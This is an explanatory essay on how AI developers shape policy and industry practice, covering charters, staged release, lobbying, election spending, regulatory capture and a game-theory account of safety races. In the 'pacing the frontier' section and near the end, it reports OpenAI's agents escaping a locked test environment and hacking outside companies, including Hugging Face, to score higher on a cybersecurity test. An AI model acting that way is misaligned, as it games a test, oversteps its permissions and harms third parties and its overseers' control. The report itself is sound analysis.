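# How AI developers try to shape policy and industry practice, and how well it works

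## What AI developers do to shape policy, and how it began

AI developers are companies that train and sell access to general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce code and answer questions on almost any subject. They also try to influence the laws that apply to them, the practices of competing companies and public opinion about the technology. Like other companies, they use lobbyists, trade associations and campaign money. They also use less common methods. They publish charters about how they will behave, study how criminals might misuse their products, hold models back from release, and write limits on their investors into their legal structure.

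Four companies matter most here. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. Since October 2025 that arm has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2021. Its co-founder Dario Amodei had previously worked at OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to its share prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Google, which owns the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Meta, which owns Facebook, are older companies that earn most of their money from advertising.

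### Why a company would want to influence rules and rivals

The most obvious reason AI companies try to shape policy is money. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. One expert thought that a company could succeed or fail depending on how an agency interprets a single line of law. Others said that companies want light regulation, predictable rules, freedom to keep researching and selling, and a good image. A former congressional staffer said that a large company may ask for a law that requires what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra on compliance while its competitors have to catch up. A policy analyst acknowledged that some companies could sincerely want to protect public safety. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so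 these are outsiders' views of the companies' motives.

A developer that believes its own technology is dangerous has a further reason to care what rivals do. Precautions take time, and if one company slows down while the others do not, it loses customers and the danger remains. In its Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It worried that work on AGI could turn into a race that left no time for safety, so it promised to promote safety research across the field. It also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This argument is convenient for a company that wants to build the most capable models anyway, and a developer that stays in front to calm a race also contributes to that race.

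Anthropic's position in 2026 is similar. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its work only if the whole industry does. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company told prospective investors its views on AI safety could bring political retaliation or disproportionate regulation. Prospectuses list almost anything that might go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence that either is likely.

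A developer has to persuade several groups. Legislators write the statutes, and regulators decide how to interpret and enforce them. Other developers can copy a precaution or undercut it. Researchers produce much of the evidence that officials use. The public votes, and two-thirds of voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026 thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

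### Four instruments

A charter is a developer's public statement of the principles it says will govern its conduct. Employees and journalists can hold the company to its wording, and officials can use it as a ready-made description of responsible conduct. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a more specific policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company will apply. A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation.

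Misuse research examines how people have used or could use AI to cause harm. Developers do it alone or with academics and security specialists. Governments have a limited view into these systems, so whoever describes the dangers first has a good chance of deciding which ones the law addresses.

Release decisions determine who gets a model and when. A developer can publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify the model (open weights), release smaller versions before larger ones while it studies their effects (staged release), or offer the model only to vetted users (restricted access). The choice directly affects how much harm the model might cause, and also shows competitors and lawmakers what a cautious company might do.

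Corporate structure is the tool least visible to outsiders. A developer can cap what its investors earn, give a nonprofit board control over the business, or adopt a legal form that includes a public purpose. Each arrangement is meant to assure regulators, staff and the public that the developer will not put profit above everything else.

OpenAI took up all four within thirteen months, between February 2018 and March 2019. Large-scale election spending came much later.

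- February 2018: Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, warned of AI-assisted hacking, drone attacks and propaganda. Three of the 26 authors worked at OpenAI, Amodei among them.
- Spring 2018: OpenAI published its Charter, with a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.
- 14 February 2019: OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, for fear of misuse. It gave its reasons in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).
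- 11 March 2019: OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit's control, which limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment.
- 2023: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, and AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House.
- August 2025: Leading the Future began work as a network of super PACs, US committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, names OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors.
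- 28 October 2025: OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, with no cap on investors' returns.
- 26 April 2026: Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five new principles for OpenAI, which he heads. He called the worry over GPT-2 misplaced, but credited it with leading the company to "iterative deployment", the release of successive models so that society can adapt to each.
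- October 2026: Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock-market listing.
- November 2026: Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, and Public First, a rival group with Anthropic's backing that wants stricter rules, came to the end of a midterm campaign in which they had spent at least $54 million and more than $63 million respectively.

OpenAI's early moves supported one another. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that researchers explore risk assessment before publication and licensed access to sensitive work. A year later OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and that May it shared the larger versions with selected partners. In announcing the decision to withhold, it quoted the Charter's forecast that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and it asked governments to track the spread and capabilities of AI more systematically. A month after the announcement, investors signed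 agreements that put the company's duty to the Charter ahead of their returns.

At that point OpenAI said it was working only on new technology, not on commercial products. Yet policy was one of the three areas in which its roughly 100 employees worked, alongside capabilities and safety. OpenAI's political work therefore began before it had much of a product to protect. That work could still serve its financial interests, because OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it would need to invest billions of dollars, and a reputation for care presumably helps to raise money.

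### Direct and indirect influence

Direct influence targets policymakers themselves, including legislators, agency officials, courts, White House offices and their staff. It includes private meetings, testimony, jobs for former officials and donations. OpenAI was using some of these methods by June 2019, when it testified in Congress about synthetic media. Such efforts have grown a good deal since. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the AI meetings registered by high-level members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry.

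Wei and colleagues also count shaping what officials know as a direct form of influence. A company can choose which risks to raise in a briefing, or argue that regulation would let China take the lead. It can also withhold information, and one expert cited how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. Experts raised this kind of agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, compared with 13 for advocacy.

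A company influences policy indirectly when it influences someone else who then influences policymakers. It may fund a university laboratory, or lend it computing power the laboratory could not otherwise afford, and so affect which questions academics study. It may also pay for sponsored articles, or send more engineers to a standards body than any civil society group can. If a grant changes a professor's research but that research never reaches a policymaker, the grant has not influenced policy.

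Rival firms should also count as intermediaries, although Wei and colleagues don't list them. In its six-month follow-up on GPT-2, OpenAI reported that the software company Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. OpenAI was describing its own success, but if its account is right, one company's decision had begun to look like common practice. Common practice in turn influences governments. One of Wei and colleagues' experts called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because officials so often defer to it.

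Election spending is hard to classify as either direct or indirect influence. A super PAC buys advertisements for voters, but its donors also want sitting legislators to notice what happens to candidates who cross them. Wei and colleagues class donations as direct. Only four of their experts thought donations were important at the time, though a fifth expected them to matter later, and that forecast has held up well. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the contributions of Brockman and his wife at $50 million over the 2026 election cycle, and those of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, at $116 million. Experts interviewed today would probably rank donations higher.

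### When influence becomes regulatory capture

Critics of the industry often say it has "captured" AI policy. Wei and colleagues, drawing on the social science literature, define regulatory capture as industry influence on policymakers that causes a policy outcome against the public interest.

The older model of capture comes from the economist George Stigler. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites his 1971 conclusion that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In this model, established companies want strict rules because such rules keep rivals out. Suppose a law requires every developer to hold a licence, and compliance costs $10 million a year. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay that, but a start-up with twenty employees would close or never open. The few companies that gain have a strong reason to lobby for the law, while the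 harm from weaker competition is spread across millions of customers, who each have little reason to organise against it. Dickinson expects technology-specific laws to favour companies such as Google and Facebook in this way, and would rather leave AI mostly to long-standing general law on contracts, fraud and liability for harm.

In later models, capture also includes the opposite result, in which companies persuade a legislature to pass a weak law, or none, when the public needed a strong one. It also includes cases where regulators fail to enforce a sound law because the industry has worn them down or persuaded them.

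Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it applied. One said that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses and so had little position to defend. That was reasonable in early 2024 but is harder to defend given Anthropic's revenue in 2026. The other argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because that already keeps newcomers out. This seems right for companies building the most capable models. It is less convincing for smaller firms that adapt open models, which a licence fee could still hurt. The older model, in which companies use regulation against competitors, is therefore still worth considering.

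Influence alone is not capture. A company may successfully lobby for a law that makes people safer, a legislature may pass a bad law with no help from industry, or companies may lobby hard and lose. None of these cases meets both conditions. Some industry involvement is necessary, because developers know things about their models that officials cannot easily find out elsewhere. A selfish motive does not prove capture either, since a company that wants the law to require its existing practices may have good ones.

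The first condition is harder to apply because someone has to define the public interest. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the experts also named innovation, fairness, privacy and economic security, and a rule that serves one goal can set back another. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about the lobbying and still disagree about whether capture took place. At the time of the interviews, most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

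There are three main views of the developers' overall influence. The first is that a developer at the frontier can raise standards across the industry, because competitors copy its precautions and lawmakers write them into law. The second is that charters, misuse research and calls for regulation mainly serve the companies, by winning them favourable rules and a good reputation. The third is that the companies' commitments may be sincere at first but give way under commercial pressure. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* takes this view of OpenAI, arguing that safeguards Altman told Congress in 2023 were important to the company's mission had become obstacles to it by 2024.

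## The case that developers should lead by example

Some developers argue that a company building the most capable models can make the whole industry safer by behaving well itself. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that advocacy without technical leadership would not be enough. Anthropic has offered an account of how one company's good conduct spreads to its competitors, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top".

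Amodei (2026) makes the fullest case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully companies train their models, how they test their safeguards and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A careful developer therefore lowers the risk from its own models, and he thinks it can also lower the risk from everyone else's. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, its practices attract talented people whom competitors also want, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. The total risk would then be lower than if Anthropic did not exist. But Anthropic could be the most careful company in the industry and still fail to lower the total risk if its presence made the others move faster.

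Amodei adds that a race to the top means proving that a company can work carefully, then relying on "market-like forces" to push competitors to do the same. He distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some practice it is known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media. He names neither the practices nor the companies, so the claim is hard to check.

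### From one company's practice to law

The argument fully works only if a frontier developer adopts a burdensome practice, its customers and staff reward it for doing so, rivals copy the practice, and governments make it law.

The practice has to involve some sacrifice, because rivals learn little from a precaution that anyone could take without giving something up. The developer must also be able to bear that sacrifice, and must be right that the practice reduces danger. In the latest example, Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic did this to better protect the model's parameters and to improve alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developer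 intends. The delay also helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But only Anthropic knows what its schedule would otherwise have been, so outsiders have to trust its account of how much it sacrificed.

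Customers and staff can reward a practice only if they can see it, tell it from an imitation and care enough to act. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubted that customers could do this. A buyer of a complex AI model, like a passenger relying on aviation software, cannot easily judge its safety. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, such as defendants kept in jail before trial because a court bought biased software. Staff are better placed, since they see the work from inside and can leave for a competitor. This may be why Amodei's best example concerns recruits.

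It is harder to tell whether investors reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. The rise is poor evidence, because Amodei had also written that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell.

Rivals will copy a practice if they would lose more recruits or sales by refusing than they would lose by adopting it. For leading by example to work, they also have to copy the substance of the practice. The companies and laboratories that followed OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 fit this part of the argument, though they presumably lost much less by delaying research than a developer would lose now by delaying a major product.

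Finally, lawmakers have to notice the practice, agree with it and act while it is still relevant. Some state AI laws do follow what developers already did, but Amodei himself is pessimistic about the speed of politics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He notes that AI models, by contrast, went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years.

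As an illustration, if each of these four requirements had a 70% chance of being met, and the chances were independent, all four would be met about 24% of the time. The process can still do some good if they aren't all met, for instance if rivals copy a practice that never becomes law. But law is the only part of the process that affects a company that doesn't care what its recruits and customers think.

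### Why a company that prefers care may still choose speed

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain how companies can end up less careful than any of them would like. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish gains the most. One company spends less on safety so it can move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens the others', which gives them a reason to cut safety too. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they are all building riskier systems.

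Economists call this a collective-action problem. The companies would all do better if they cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of spending on safety, which companies can do while competing hard on everything else. Some collective-action problems benefit the public, such as price wars, in which companies lose but customers pay less. A race that cuts safety is more like pollution, because much of the damage falls on outsiders.

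Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they do not race in the same way. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability law and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures were weak in AI in 2019. There were few rules, developers could move to another country fairly easily, and even the developers had trouble measuring how dangerous a system was.

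In a small example of the problem, two companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each company, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. So A prefers speed whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both choose speed and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had been careful.

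A would choose to be fast even if it trusted B to be careful. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will be careful. Being careful is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to A, and being fast is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Being fast is therefore worth exactly 1 more at every value of *p*, including when A is certain that B will be careful.

A penalty on speed can change this. Suppose a fast company loses 1.5 through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Against a careful rival it now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by being careful. Against a fast rival it gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by being careful. Each company now does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Any penalty for speed or reward for care of more than 1 has this effect.

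Amodei in effect claims that recruits, customers and journalists provide a reward for care of more than 1. If they do, a good example may be enough. If the reward is only 0.5, both companies still choose speed, even though care has become more attractive.

Askell and colleagues identify five changes that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a quantity in the example. A company can become more confident that its rival will be careful (*p*). Mutual care can become more valuable (the 3). A careful company can lose less when its rival is fast (the 1), and a fast company can gain less when its rival is careful (the 4). The outcome when both are fast can become worse (the 2). Some of these changes can make a company's choice depend on whether it trusts its rival. Suppose mutual care were worth 5 to each company, perhaps because customers trusted the whole industry more. Being careful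 would then be worth 1 + 4*p* and being fast 2 + 2*p*, so A would choose care if it thought B would probably do the same. In that case, a company that is visibly careful can change what its rival does.

Real companies also face the choice many times. If each stays careful until the other is fast, and is then fast forever, a company that breaks the pattern gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 in every later round. Care is the better choice as long as a point in the next round is worth more than half a point now. Askell and colleagues accept that one-off games are too pessimistic for this reason, but they warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, because companies would have little time to retaliate. A company also can't respond to a rival's corner-cutting unless it can detect it.

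Their analysis has other limits. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, although in many markets the second company does better by learning from the first. It treats care as all or nothing, but a company can spend a bit more or less on safety, so a reward of 0.5 might have some effect in practice. It also assumes that companies care only about profit. The three researchers did not believe this and worried that saying it too often could help make it true.

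A careful company can prove that a practice is feasible and show roughly what it costs, which helps lawmakers decide whether to require it. It can also give rivals a reason to expect care, which helps if they would be careful in return. But example alone cannot make care worthwhile for a rival that nobody rewards or punishes. That rival gets the payoff of 4 and leaves the careful company with 1. Someone has to supply the penalty or reward, and the history of self-regulation suggests that government backing helps. Askell and colleagues compare the US nuclear industry's inspection body with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemical industry. The nuclear body has the better reputation, possibly because a federal regulator monitors its work and can impose sanctions.

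### "Pacing the frontier" in 2026

In 2026 developers began to say something similar about themselves. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman later thought the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". A game structured like the example above is usually called a prisoner's dilemma.

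A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). On the first day, 1,134 people signed, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

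The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI supported the idea but placed the need "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Signing a letter is easy, but if over a thousand insiders want government help to slow down, they probably doubt that their employers would manage it alone.

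Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September and called for an immediate slowdown in AI progress, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outpace developers' ability to understand and control their models. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

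He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models are much more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He was not asking companies to stop training models.

His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
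- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while keeping their lead.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, which is consistent with the two-company example. Evaluators let companies see whether their rivals are being careful, but they do not by themselves make speed less profitable. The limits in the other two steps could, but no company can impose those alone.

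The essay won wide agreement among the leaders of rival companies, and one specific promise. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

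Governments were less receptive. Alberto writes that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* saw the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Some critics dismissed the essay as marketing before Anthropic's share sale, while others thought it far too weak.

By 30 November both leading companies were asking for common rules. Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research if it judges the model safe for internal use. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the two waits to the need to balance safety against investors' pressure to keep up. The gap also roughly fits the two-company example, since a company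 may be willing to slow down somewhat on its own, but not by the full amount while its rivals don't slow down at all.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. They also said pausing the training of OpenAI's most capable models in September had come at a "real competitive cost".

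### Does staying at the frontier speed up the race?

The main objection to leading by example is that a developer has to stay near the front to do it, and another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Askell and colleagues argue that when the leading companies are close together, each has more to gain by cutting corners, because a small increase in speed can change who is ahead. A careful company that catches up with the leaders could therefore make them less careful, even if it cuts no corners itself.

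Anthropic has kept developing new models. It released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. That same month, METR, the nonprofit evaluating Anthropic's models and safety practices, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reports.

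Amodei accepts a "real tension" between a leading company's greater power to get others to improve and the way its lead speeds up the field. He answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall despite many mistakes. He also thinks that if careful developers stopped, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, it would rather have safety-focused companies at the frontier than leave it to others.

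Much depends on whether other companies would have built equally capable models at about the same time anyway. If so, Anthropic has done little to speed up AI development and may have added a good deal of caution. If competition from Anthropic brought those models forward, Anthropic is part of the reason they are coming. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it, so its record cannot settle the question as firmly as Amodei suggests.

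He also concedes in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. The size of that difference matters, because if a company six months behind the leader could still attract the best researchers and embarrass its rivals into copying it, Anthropic could slow down by much more than six weeks without losing this influence.

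## The case that developers' influence serves the developers

Many critics think that developers influence policy mainly for their own benefit, but they disagree about what the companies want. Civil-society groups and critical scholars mostly suspect them of using safety research and voluntary promises to get weak rules, or none. Some investors, Trump administration officials and supporters of open models instead suspect developers such as Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get strict rules that smaller rivals could not meet.

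The weak-rules version of this case predicts that a company will praise voluntary commitments and tell lawmakers to wait, while the strict-rules version predicts that it will ask for binding law soon, preferably law that costs its competitors more than it costs the company.

### Safety research as a route to weak rules

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue for the weak-rules version in detail. They start from legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing programs such as Napster. Wu argued that a company can reduce the burden of a law by avoiding it or changing it. A company can avoid a law by making violations hard to detect or by getting the same result through conduct the law does not cover. It can change a law, usually by lobbying. Wu treated computer code mainly as a tool for avoidance, but Yew and Judge think AI companies can use technology both to avoid laws and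 to change them.

Their examples of avoidance concern data. Privacy law generally applies to information about identifiable people, so a company benefits if it can argue that its data no longer identifies anyone. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. Google said neither company could see the other's identifiable customer data, but Google still learned which advertisements worked. In 2021 Google told EU officials that some privacy techniques, such as training a model across users' own devices, would prevent it from showing that certain systems met the draft AI Act's data requirements. Adobe promoted its image generator, Firefly, as designed not to infringe copyright, but up to 14% of Firefly's training data may have come from Midjourney, another generator, which was itself trained on real pictures.

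Yew and Judge also discuss attempts to change the law. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, saying it mattered to innovation, and the final Act exempts open-source systems except in certain uses, such as high-risk ones. Companies also describe methods in which one AI model supervises another. Yew and Judge worry that lawmakers will accept these methods as a substitute for human oversight, and that it will become harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

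Their most important example is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. A developer publishes a safety framework and presents its tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs more safeguards. It also tells lawmakers that the science of testing is too young to support detailed law. OpenAI called the science "nascent" in 2023, and in 2024 Amodei wrote about a California safety bill that the science's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Developers and governments then pay for more research on testing. The research makes the tests look more authoritative, which makes the voluntary frameworks look more adequate. Because the science is never quite finished, there is always a reason to delay the law.

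Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters start a small, controlled fire to stop a large one. They note Anthropic's 2023 statement that its framework would not alter current uses of Claude. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since Anthropic wrote the framework for more dangerous models than it was then selling.

A company can trust a test and still oppose writing it into law without contradicting itself, because it can revise a bad test in a week, while a legislature may take years. The argument about young science can be both true and useful to the company. Yew and Judge accept something like this, since they do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people. They show how safety work could delay regulation, but not that it delayed any particular law. Their closest example is the EU exemption, and legislators may have had their own reasons for it.

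Anthropic's recent proposals also fit the argument poorly. On 30 November 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for government power to stop the training and release of models, according to *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a hostile account on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. A company that only wanted to postpone regulation would be unlikely to ask for this. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic risks little by asking while the president opposes a slowdown.

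Companies can also get weak rules without talking about safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and argues that both companies and governments use it to justify dismantling rules. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, describes an aggressive campaign to present regulation as the enemy of innovation, and a complete reversal of the US federal government's position. This explanation can hold even if the companies' warnings are sincere, and it may fit companies that rarely give any.

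### AGI as a business story

AI Now has also published an explanation of why a company would advertise the dangers of its own product. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) argues that the prospect of AGI took the place of a business plan at OpenAI. In 2019 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. It had told investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. Merchant thinks this story attracted researchers, press coverage and capital, and later helped sell software to managers, because a product that might be dangerously powerful sounds as if it could do a lot of work. He thinks the story also made OpenAI look like the responsible company to buy from, and in 2023 helped Altman become the industry's main spokesman on regulation in Washington and Europe.

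Merchant's evidence is mostly about timing. OpenAI put AGI at the centre of its Charter in April 2018, two months after it announced new donors and the departure of Elon Musk, a co-founder and major funder. Its decision to withhold GPT-2 in February 2019 brought it more attention than anything since its launch, and it announced its capped-profit company a month later. That July, OpenAI put AGI in the headline when it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

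But OpenAI raised money and reorganised so often that almost any announcement would fall close to one or the other. Merchant does not count the times when OpenAI talked about AGI and had nothing to gain. One of his cases also fits badly, because the announcement of Microsoft's further $10 billion in January 2023 did not mention AGI. His doubts about whether generative AI would ever pay for itself look weaker given Anthropic's revenue in 2026. A company with that much revenue has less need for a story to substitute for a business, though it may still want one to raise capital.

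Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Merchant says it is "immaterial" whether people at OpenAI believe in the risks, since the warnings help to sell the product either way. That argument is reasonable as an account of what the warnings do for OpenAI, but it is less helpful to a legislator, who needs to know whether the company would keep giving them if they started to cost it money.

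### Warnings as a route to strict rules

David Sacks has been the most persistent advocate of the strict-rules version. He is a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. In May 2025 he said on a podcast that Anthropic exaggerated legitimate concerns, such as mass unemployment and AI beyond human control, beyond what the evidence supported. That October, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media). Sacks responded that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

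In August 2026 Sacks attacked the idea of an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees US stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China moved ahead. He attributed the idea to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

The economic argument is that a large company can absorb fixed costs, such as audits, more easily than a start-up can. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts these costs with product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products do and so tends to pay more as it grows. The column criticizes Amodei for calling for audits in his September essay without mentioning liability there. It also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which never approved a new major carrier in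 40 years.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that government officials wanted a concentrated industry. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, he described meetings in Washington at which officials told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and that he should not fund AI start-ups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes his account. The account is one participant's recollection, partly in paraphrase, and it describes what officials wanted without showing that any developer asked them for it.

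Some people with different interests share the worry. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly. He would presumably make money from an oligopoly that included Anthropic, so his warning deserves more weight than a competitor's would. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

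The claim that developers exaggerate has become harder to defend since Sacks first made it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked other companies. Anthropic had warned about this type of failure, though the incident fell far short of a superintelligence beyond human control. That September Sacks wrote that AI companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

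### What the exemptions answer

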